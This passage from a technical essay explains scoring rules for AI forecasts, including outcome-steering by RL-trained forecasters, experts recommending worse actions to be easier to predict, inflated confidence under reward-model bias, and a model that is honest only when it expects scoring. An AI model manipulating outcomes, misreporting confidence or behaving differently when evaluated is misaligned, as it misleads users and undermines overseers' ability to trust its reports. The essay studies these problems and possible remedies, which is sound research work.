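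The forecaster knows how readers will react, so an honest forecast must equal the chance of a run after publication, or f(p) = p. Such a forecast is called a fixed point of f. The fixed points here are 10%, 60% and 90%, because f(p) equals p only when one of the brackets is zero. If the newspaper publishes 10%, few readers panic and the chance of a run is 10%. If it publishes 90%, many panic and the chance is 90%. If it publishes 50%, the chance becomes 47.6%, so the forecast is false.

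If a forecast of p makes the chance of a run f(p), its expected log score is f(p) ln p + (1 − f(p)) ln(1 − p). The table splits this into the expected score an honest forecast would get at the same chance of a run and the loss from misreporting that chance.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Honest score at that chance | Loss from misreporting | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
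| 0.055 | 0.086 | −0.293 | 0.008 | −0.301 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.673 | 0 | −0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |
| 0.973 | 0.937 | −0.252 + 0.018 = −0.234 | 0.018 | −0.252 |

The forecast with the highest expected log score is about 97.3%. A forecaster that maximizes this score will therefore make a run likely, although it could have published an honest forecast of 10% and the bank would probably have survived. It will also overstate the danger, because raising the forecast from 90% to 97.3% adds 0.091 to the expected score by making a run more predictable and subtracts only 0.018 for the misreport.

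The Brier score does worse than the log score here. A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by forecasting a 100% chance of a run, although the chance would then be 94.6%. The log score rules out that forecast because its penalty would be infinite if no run happened.

### Why the best forecast is almost never honest

The derivative of the expected log score shows what goes wrong. When p rises, the expected score changes at the rate

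f′(p) ln[p/(1 − p)] + [f(p) − p]/[p(1 − p)].

The second term is the ordinary incentive for honesty, which pushes the forecast towards the true chance and disappears at a fixed point. The first term is the incentive to make the event more predictable. It remains at a fixed point unless the forecast is 50% or a small change in the forecast would not affect the event. In the bank example, the first term is 1.41 at 90%, so a higher forecast scores better, and −0.88 at 10%, so a lower forecast scores better.

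Oesterheld and colleagues proved that all strictly proper scores have the same problem. For any such score and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, the public could react in a way that makes that forecast the only honest one but gives another forecast a higher expected score. For example, suppose the chance of an event is 0.9p + 0.06 after a forecast of p. The only honest forecast is 60%, which has an expected log score of −0.673. A forecast of 99% raises the chance to 95.1% and the expected score to −0.235.

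Such cases are common. If the public's reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best forecast is honest is zero, excluding forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. This is because the best forecast can be honest only if both terms are zero at the same point.

The error may still be small. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × p(1 − p) ln[p/(1 − p)].

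The factor after f′(p) is never larger than about 0.224. If a one-point change in the forecast moves the true chance by at most half a point, the forecast with the highest expected score is wrong by at most about 11 points. The limit under the Brier score is 25 points. Oesterheld and colleagues' general bound has the same form for any smooth proper score. It multiplies the forecaster's influence, which creates the incentive to misreport, by the slope of the honest forecaster's reward curve. It then divides by the curve's curvature, because greater curvature increases the penalty for misreporting.

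With two outcomes, developers who know a limit on the forecaster's influence can use this to design a score that keeps the error as small as they like. The slope of an exponential reward curve, e^(kp), is always 1/k of its curvature. If the influence is at most one half, k = 50 keeps the error within one percentage point. But a small misreport then lowers the expected score about 4,200 times as much near 67% as near 50%, so a model trained on this score might learn to forecast well in one part of the range and badly in another. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every score with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially.

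The exponential score also favors some honest forecasts over others. In the bank example, it would lead to a forecast very close to 90%, because its reward curve rises with p. A score with the mirror-image curve would lead to a forecast close to 10%. Someone would have to know in advance which forecast is better for depositors.

With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every public reaction with a given amount of influence on the outcome. The forecaster can move between forecasts that would earn the same reward if they were true. If the public reacts to the move by making the outcome more predictable, the forecaster can gain enough reward to offset the loss from misreporting.

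To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with the quadratic score, which is equivalent to the Brier score. In one set there were five outcomes, and the true distribution was a weighted average of five random distributions, with the forecast supplying the weights. They measured the error as the square root of the summed squared errors, so wrongly moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another gives an error of about 0.1. In 948 completed runs, the best-scoring forecast had an average error of 0.100 and was on average 0.152 from the fixed point. The error correlated somewhat more strongly with how uneven the honest forecast was (0.41) than with the forecaster's influence (0.31). In these artificial worlds the forecast alone determines the outcome probabilities, so the results show that large errors are possible, but not how large they would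 be for a real newspaper.

### Training that takes the outcome as given

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest keeping the score but changing what the forecaster optimizes. The forecaster would choose the best report for a given chance of the event, ignoring the report's effect on that chance. This removes the first term of the derivative. A forecast that is best in this sense must be a fixed point, because under a strictly proper score, the only best report is then the true chance.

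Suppose the newspaper retrains its model repeatedly. The first model learned from years in which nobody published such forecasts, and it puts the chance of a run at 20%. Publishing that forecast lowers the chance to 15.8%. A second model, trained on what happened after many forecasts of 20%, predicts 15.8%, and publishing this lowers the chance to 12.9%. The next models predict 12.9% and 11.3%, and the series approaches 10%. Each model is slightly wrong because it learned from what happened after its predecessor's forecasts, not its own, but the error shrinks with each retraining.

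Repeated retraining is sure to settle on a stable forecast if a one-point change in the forecast always moves the event's probability by less than one point. If people react more strongly than that, and in the opposite direction, each new model can overshoot, and the forecasts may keep swinging back and forth instead of settling.

Ordinary gradient descent on log loss also leads towards fixed points under suitable conditions. After each outcome, it moves the forecast in the direction that would have scored better on that outcome, without accounting for how a different forecast might have changed the outcome.

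RL lacks this protection because it also reinforces forecasts that scored well because they changed the event. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that policy gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, would therefore optimize the full expected score. If the newspaper trained its model by RL on the outcomes of its published forecasts, the reports would tend towards 97.3%, or perhaps the weaker optimum at 5.5% if they started low. AlphaBet avoided this problem because its training events had already resolved.

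A model trained only on past data has never been rewarded for influencing an event, so it may just report the probabilities its understanding of the world implies. If that understanding includes the effect of its own forecast, the only consistent reports are fixed points, which are probabilities that remain correct after people react to them. But training on past data doesn't determine how the model will behave once people act on its forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways a model could learn or be selected to steer outcomes. It might have learned to search for the report with the highest expected score, which is the honest report for past events but may not be for future events that the forecast can affect. Developers or the market might also keep the models that score best after deployment, which would favor models whose forecasts make events more predictable,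 even if gradient descent did not. The paper's evidence is theoretical, and it doesn't show any of this happening in a deployed model.

Even when training produces an honest forecast, it does not select for one with a good outcome. In the bank example, retraining that starts from a forecast of 59% ends at 10%, and retraining that starts from 61% ends at 90%. The fixed point at 60% is unstable, so a small error in either direction grows. The log score does not favor either final forecast, because both earn −0.325. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than a system that chooses among fixed points to raise its score, since the result depends on accidents of training and not on a preference for predictable events. That is a reasonable view of the system's incentives, but the outcome for depositors still depends on the starting forecast, so it needs checking. One precaution in their paper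 is to use such a forecaster only where there is a single, desirable fixed point.

### When no honest forecast exists

If the chance of the event varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast always equals the chance it produces, and is called a fixed point. If people react suddenly at some threshold, there may be no fixed point. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers introduce social distancing if the forecast chance of a surge in Covid-19 cases is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the surge, and without it the surge always comes. A forecast above 50% therefore makes the chance of a surge 0%, and a forecast of 50% or less makes it 100%, so no forecast is correct.

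Forecasting the outcome under each policy separately avoids this problem. For example, the forecast could give a 100% chance of a surge without distancing and 0% with it. Publishing these numbers may change the policy, but it doesn't change what would happen under either one. Boeken and colleagues proved that these conditional forecasts always have a correct answer if the forecast affects the outcome only through the policy. Retraining also works better because the correct forecast for each policy stays the same from one model to the next. Each model learns the true chances for the policies in its training data, but it learns nothing about a policy that nobody has tried.

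### Forecasts that guide a decision

Conditional forecasts create a new scoring problem because only one policy is carried out. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, give the example of a television network with one free slot and two possible shows. The network asks an expert for each show's chance of attracting ten million viewers and airs the one with the higher forecast. It will never find out how the other show would have done, so it can't score that forecast.

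The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 how an expert can exploit this. Suppose the first show has a 50% chance of success and the second has 25%. If the expert reports both honestly, the network airs the first show and the expert's expected log score is −0.693. If the expert instead reports 20% for the first show and an honest 25% for the second, the network airs the second and the expected score rises to −0.562. The false forecast is never scored because the first show doesn't air. The network gets the worse show because its result is easier to predict.

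Othman and Sandholm proposed a reward that solves this problem when there are two outcomes. The expert receives 2p − p² if the chosen option succeeds and −p² if it fails, where p is the option's forecast chance of success. An honest expert's expected reward is then p², which is 0.25 for the better show and 0.0625 for the worse one. RLCR later used the same reward, and it works for the same reason in both cases.

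The expert still has no strict incentive to be honest about the show that the network rejects. It could report 30% or 40% for that show instead of 25% without changing the decision or the score. Othman and Sandholm proved that no score can fix this if the network uses a deterministic rule to choose a show.

Chen and Kash proved that a strictly proper score does exist if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the expert reports. For example, the network could air the show with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other show 10% of the time, and divide the log score by the probability of the choice it made. The expert's expected reward is then the sum of the expected log scores for the two shows, whichever the network prefers, so the best reports are 50% and 25%. However, the network airs the worse show one time in ten, and dividing by 0.1 makes some penalties ten times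 as large. Hudson objects that few people could commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. Making that action very unlikely would reduce the danger, but a model would then need a vast amount of training data to learn from the rare cases.

The network's problem becomes harder when there are more than two outcomes. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result, while the client always follows the recommendation. Suppose the best action leads to one of ten equally likely outcomes and a bad action leads to one outcome for certain. The log score gives an honest prediction −2.303 for the best action and 0 for the bad one, so the expert scores higher by recommending the bad action. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that if a score always makes it optimal to recommend the best action, it can strictly reward the expert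 for predicting that action's expected value to the client, but not for getting the rest of the distribution right. If it did, the expert would sometimes recommend a worse action that was easier to predict.

They interpret the scores that do work as offers of shares in the client's project, at prices that rise with the number bought. Othman and Sandholm's reward fits this description. An expert who reports a 50% chance of success in effect pays a total of 0.25 for one share, which pays 1 if the show succeeds. An expert who reports 25% in effect buys half a share for 0.0625. The number of shares reveals the expert's belief, and owning them gives the expert a stake in the show's success.

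Boeken and colleagues found a partial exception. If the client knows that the expected values of any two actions differ by at least some amount, it can pay the expert the value of the result plus a small, strictly proper score for the full prediction. If the score can never exceed that amount, the expert can't gain by recommending a worse action to get a higher score. The client must be able to state its own values as numbers, which Hudson considers one of the hardest parts of making AI systems safe.

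Another of their remedies removes the reward for predictability. It requires several outcomes under the same forecast, such as ten similar cases all forecast at 60%. If the event happens in seven of them, the raw squared error is (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. The scorer subtracts an estimate of the part due to chance, 0.7 × 0.3/9 = 0.023, and gets −0.013. A single result can be negative, but on average the penalty equals the squared difference between the forecast and the true chance. The average penalty is therefore zero at every fixed point, so the forecaster gains nothing by making events more predictable. In the bank example, this would require many similar banks, each with its own depositors who react independently.

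### Scoring several forecasters together

Hudson's remedy uses at least two forecasters and needs neither random choices nor a numerical statement of the client's values. Each forecaster's reward is its own score for the chosen option minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. If the forecasters steer the client towards a more predictable option, all their scores rise together and their rewards do not change.

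In the television example, suppose the network asks two experts and uses the more favorable forecast for each show. If both experts are honest, both score 0. If one reports 20% for the first show, the network still airs it because the other expert reported 50%, and the dishonest expert loses 0.223 on average. If one instead reports 60% for the second show, the network airs it, and that expert loses 0.253 on average.

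Hudson proved that under this arrangement the client takes its preferred action in every equilibrium and all forecasters are honest about that action. Among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores can achieve this. Unlike a prize for the best forecaster, the reward depends on the size of the difference between scores, so forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating to come first.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. A forecaster with better information than the rest may have a reason to steer the client towards an option where its advantage is large. The client also has to describe its options in enough detail. In Hudson's example, someone who asks only which restaurant to visit can still be influenced by the forecast when choosing a meal there.

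Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately accounted for how the forecasts affected the client's choice. A model trained on its own log score became the most accurate about the actions the client chose, but its forecasts across all eight actions got worse and the client's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy and the client's results kept improving.

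A second experiment started with a model that had already learned to manipulate the client. Training that ignored the effect of the model's predictions on the client's choice reduced the manipulation. Zero-sum training against a slightly different version of the same model reduced it faster and further, perhaps because the client then tried a wider range of actions.

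## Other rewards on the same number, and reports that are never scored

A forecaster with no influence over an event may still care about more than its expected score, which breaks Assumption 2. Economists and statisticians have studied this problem in people for decades. It arises in language models when developers train them on several rewards, and it may also arise when users read reports that nobody will score.

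### What people do under proper scores

*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) reprints a 1988 analysis by Kadane and Robert Winkler of an expert who is paid for stating a probability and may also have a stake in the event. If every extra dollar is worth the same to the expert, the stake doesn't affect which report is best. For example, a shareholder gains when the company wins a contract, whatever probability the shareholder reported.

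Most people value an extra dollar less the more they have, and this alone distorts their best report under a scoring rule. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* recounts a 1970 result by Winkler and Allan Murphy that cautious people report nearly equal probabilities, while people who like risk report probabilities close to 0 or 1. The cautious reporter described earlier, who values a score s at −e^(−s), reports about 60% when it believes 70%. If the event would also bring it a gain of 1 on the same scale, its best report falls to about 48%, because a lower report scores better when the event doesn't happen and the reporter misses that gain.

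When the reporter has no stake, smaller payments reduce the distortion, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short range. With a tenth of the payment, the same reporter says 68%.

Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, proposed a different remedy, in which the score determines the person's chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who wants the prize should want the highest chance of winning it, whatever their attitude to risk. In the paper's experiments, people's reports were closer to the true probabilities than under the ordinary quadratic score. The remedy doesn't work for a cautious person with a stake in the outcome, because the prize is worth more to them in one outcome than in the other. In the example above, their best report would be about 46%.

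People often misreport under the lottery even without a stake. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the chance that a red urn had been selected rather than a blue one, then asked them to report that chance for an opportunity to win $8. All the students were told that accurate reports gave them the best chance of winning, but only some saw how each possible report would affect that chance. The table shows how often students reported a different number from the one they were given.

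| What the students saw | All questions | Chance was 50% | Chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning for each report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| No numbers about winning | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

Seeing the incentives nearly doubled the rate of false reports, and most of the increase came from reports that were too close to 50%. Risk aversion didn't predict who made these errors. Danz and colleagues point to how little an error lowers the chance of winning. A student who knows that the chance of red is 80% and reports 70% lowers their overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%, but raises their chance if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%. Some students said they deliberately reported 50% because it guaranteed them a 75% chance of the prize.

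In other experiments, Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout found that the lottery did make people behave as if they valued money linearly. But the lottery may not be worth the trouble. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared such methods with simply asking people for their beliefs and found that the more complex methods didn't always produce better data.

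RL avoids some of these difficulties. It makes reports with a higher average reward more common, so it is risk-neutral unless the algorithm rescales the rewards, as standard GRPO does. It also doesn't require the model to understand the scoring rule. As with the shareholder, a second reward that doesn't depend on the reported number leaves the best number to report unchanged. A second reward that does depend on it can change the best number, even for a risk-neutral reporter.

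### A bonus for sounding sure

Suppose developers reward a model with the log score of its stated confidence, q, and also use a reward that favors replies that sound sure. The simplest version adds a bonus of k times q. If the answer is fixed and has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q) + kq.

Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by q(1 − q) gives

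p − q + kq(1 − q) = 0.

Without the bonus, the best report is q = p. With k = 0.5, a model whose answer has a 60% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by reporting about 70%. The table gives the best report for other cases.

| Chance of being right | Best report, k = 0.5 | Best report, k = 1 | Best report, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
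| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The bonus distorts reports most for answers that are probably wrong, where honesty matters most. When k is 2, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting a 50% chance that an answer is right when its own estimate is 0%.

These reports would still be useful. Answers more likely to be correct would still get higher numbers, so AUROC wouldn't change, and anyone who knew k could recover the true chance as q − kq(1 − q). But a real preference for confident replies probably varies with the topic, wording and length of the reply, so there would be no single k to look up.

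The bonus distorts reports less under the log score than under the Brier score at the same weight. Under the Brier score, the best report is p + k/2, up to a maximum of 1. With k = 0.5, the best report is 85% when the chance of a correct answer is 60%, and 100% whenever that chance is 75% or more. Under the log score, it is never optimal to report 100% for an answer that might be wrong, because the penalty for being wrong would be infinite.

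### Reward models that prefer confidence

The bonus simplifies something researchers found in 2024. To train a model on human preferences, developers usually collect pairs of replies, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the choices. The reward model's scores then serve as the reward in RL.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models give higher scores to replies that state high confidence. The researchers took replies from a standard set of preference comparisons and made two copies of each. They added a random confidence from 0 to 3 out of 10 to one copy and from 7 to 10 to the other. The reward models consistently gave the higher score to the copy with the higher stated confidence, whether people had originally preferred or rejected the reply. The two copies were otherwise identical, so the quality of the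 answer can't explain the difference.

They then trained Llama3-8B with PPO in several ways and measured its ECE when it answered without first reasoning.

| Test questions | Before RL | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence requested | The same, with a corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 |
| Science exams | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 |
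| Everyday knowledge | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 |
| Counting objects | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 |

Ordinary PPO lowered ECE on four of the six datasets in these tests, although Leng and colleagues conclude that it harms calibration. When a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence, so that the reward model could reward the number directly, ECE rose on five of the six. On school mathematics, the model trained this way was right 10.5% of the time, with an ECE of 89.5% and an AUROC of exactly 0.5. These figures fit a model that claimed full confidence in every answer.

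For the last column, Leng and colleagues trained the reward model further to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. This lowered ECE on every dataset, but the resulting reward isn't a proper score, because the comparisons used in training don't determine whether 60% or 80% is the better report for a doubtful answer.

They also tried a simpler correction, which lowered ECE more on most of these tests. It scores the reply with the stated confidence removed and compares that score with a running average of past scores. If the score is above average, stating higher confidence raises the reward, and if it is below average, stating lower confidence does. The reward is linear in the stated confidence, so the best report is always 0 or 10. As with the linear score, a model that fully optimized this reward would exaggerate, so an incentive for honesty can't explain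 the lower ECE. More likely, the correction reduced existing overconfidence, and training ended before the model reached the extremes.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with confident phrases 0.82, and statements with hedges −1.86. Human raters also disliked hedging but did not particularly favor expressions of certainty. Training on such preferences rewards a model for leaving out its doubts, even if it doesn't reward adding "I'm certain".

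These experiments used older models, but newer reasoning models are still overconfident. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives one reason why later training on a proper score may not fix this. RL can reinforce only the reports a model makes. If, after earlier training, a model states 60% once in 10,000 replies, then sampling eight replies per prompt will produce that number for about one prompt in 1,250, however well it would score. The paper adds a short stage of supervised training before RL, which teaches the model to use a wide range of numbers based on its own sampled answers. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks and several RL methods.

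Tan and colleagues saw overconfidence under lenient rewards on BigMath, and also on their other datasets and in their other models. The exception was one model on the harder mathematics problems, where many replies had an invalid format.

### Reports that nobody scores

Developers apply the log score during training, when they know the right answers. Users read the model's confidence later, when usually nobody will score it. The training can still have worked, because its changes to the model's parameters remain. But Gibbs' inequality doesn't apply to a report that earns no score, so whether the model stays truthful depends on what it learned.

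Training may have given the model a habit of reporting certain numbers after certain kinds of questions and answers. The model would then keep reporting them whether or not anyone is scoring, and the main danger would be the usual problem of new questions differing from those in training.

Alternatively, the model may pursue some goal and state accurate probabilities because it expects this to earn a high score or help it pass a test. It would have no such reason when it expected no score. Both models would give the same reports during training, with the same reward and ECE, so good training results can't show which one the developers have.

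A goal-directed model that can't tell which reports will be scored may still do best by reporting honestly. If one report in ten is scored at random, its expected log score is a tenth as large, but the best report is the same. Other incentives then have more influence. Suppose the model also gets a bonus of 0.05 times its stated confidence, whether or not the report is scored. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the best report is about 61% when every report is scored, 70% when one in ten is scored, and 93% when one in 100 is scored.

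Some current models can recognize that they are being evaluated. This ability would let a goal-directed model report different probabilities when it expects to be scored. But it is not evidence that any model misreports its confidence, since a model could recognize every test and still report the same probabilities outside tests.

A direct test would be to ask a model the same questions in two settings, one resembling an exam and the other ordinary use, and secretly score both. If the answers were equally accurate but the stated confidence was higher in ordinary use, that would be a reason for concern. It wouldn't prove that the model was pursuing a score, because a habit learned from exam-like prompts might also weaken when the prompts look different. Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the wording of the question fixed and varying only whether the model has reason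 to believe that someone will score its reply.

### Questions with no answer key

Some questions can't be scored even in training, because nobody knows the answer or the answer is a matter of opinion. In 2004 the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest answers to such questions, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the other respondents will give each answer. The score has two parts:

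score = ln(actual share giving this answer / average predicted share) + Σⱼ xⱼ ln(yⱼ/xⱼ),

where xⱼ is the actual share giving answer j and yⱼ is the respondent's prediction of it. The average in the first part is a geometric mean.

The first part of the score rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. This favors honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about the opinions of others. The second part is a log score for the predictions, with an added amount that makes a perfect prediction score 0. *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) uses Gibbs' inequality to show why logarithmic payoffs reward honesty.

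Suppose everyone agrees beforehand that a film is equally likely to be one that 80% of viewers like or one that 40% like. A viewer who liked it now thinks the first case has a two-thirds chance, and predicts that 67% of viewers liked it. A viewer who disliked it puts the first case at one quarter and predicts 50%. If everyone else is honest, the first part of the score has these expected values:

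| Viewer's real opinion | Says "liked it" | Says "disliked it" |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it | 0.047 | −0.280 |
| Disliked it | −0.194 | 0.110 |

Each viewer does best by answering honestly, even though nobody decides whether the film is good. When everyone is honest, a viewer's total score equals the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual distribution of opinions, minus the group's average of that logarithm. The method thus applies the log score to a distribution that the viewers themselves reveal.

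The proof assumes that respondents have the same starting beliefs about how opinions might be distributed, though the person running the survey doesn't have to know those beliefs. It also assumes that respondents are neutral about risk and that there are infinitely many of them, so no single answer changes the totals. Even then, honesty is best only if the others are honest too, and the scores would be the same if everyone said the opposite of what they thought.

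*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used the truth serum to train a model not to adopt a user's mistaken opinions. After a user stated a view, the model answered a true-or-false question 64 times, and each reply counted as a respondent. Each reply contained an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would answer "true". The truth serum score was the GRPO reward, and training did not use the correct answers.

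Before training, the user's view changed the model's answer on 23% of questions. Training reduced this to 4% and raised accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. When Mytsyk and colleagues removed the reward for good predictions, the improvement disappeared. The changes are large, but the test had only 100 questions, and they trained each version once.

The incentive for truth may not be responsible for this success. Mytsyk and colleagues also tried Robust BTS, a variant designed to make honesty an equilibrium in small groups, and it didn't reduce the problem. They did reduce it with a simpler method that rewards rarer answers more and requires no predictions. They conjecture that rewarding rare answers made the difference. This would make sense if most replies followed the user, because an independent answer would then be rare.

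Training with this reward also can't recover once the replies are unanimous. If all 64 replies agree with the user and predict complete agreement, each scores 0 and the model learns nothing from them. Two of the training runs collapsed in this way. The proofs compare average rewards, but they don't establish that GRPO, which also divides the rewards by their standard deviation, will move the model towards honesty.

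*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a related method with several models. A small "expert" model predicts one participant's answer, first without help and then after seeing another participant's answer. The second participant's reward is the increase in the log probability that the expert gives to the first participant's answer. If that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is ln 2.5, or about 0.916. The idea is that honest, informative answers help to predict what others will say. The expert's probabilities receive a log score, which rewards honest reports.

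Their first proof again assumes shared starting beliefs. A second proof relaxes this assumption and shows that honesty is approximately best if there are many participants and experts whose beliefs come from the same population.

To test the method, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to favor the one with the higher peer score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and no special training. Rewards from a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly worked less well. A persuasive false answer can mislead a weak judge, but the expert only has to identify which answers help to predict others.

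That advantage depends on how the other participants answer. The training experiment used four copies of one model, and only one was instructed to deceive, so the honest participants were in the majority. Qiu and colleagues prove their results for a single participant that lies, and leave collusion as an open problem. A mistake that most participants share is even harder to handle, because they can earn high scores by reporting what they sincerely but wrongly believe.
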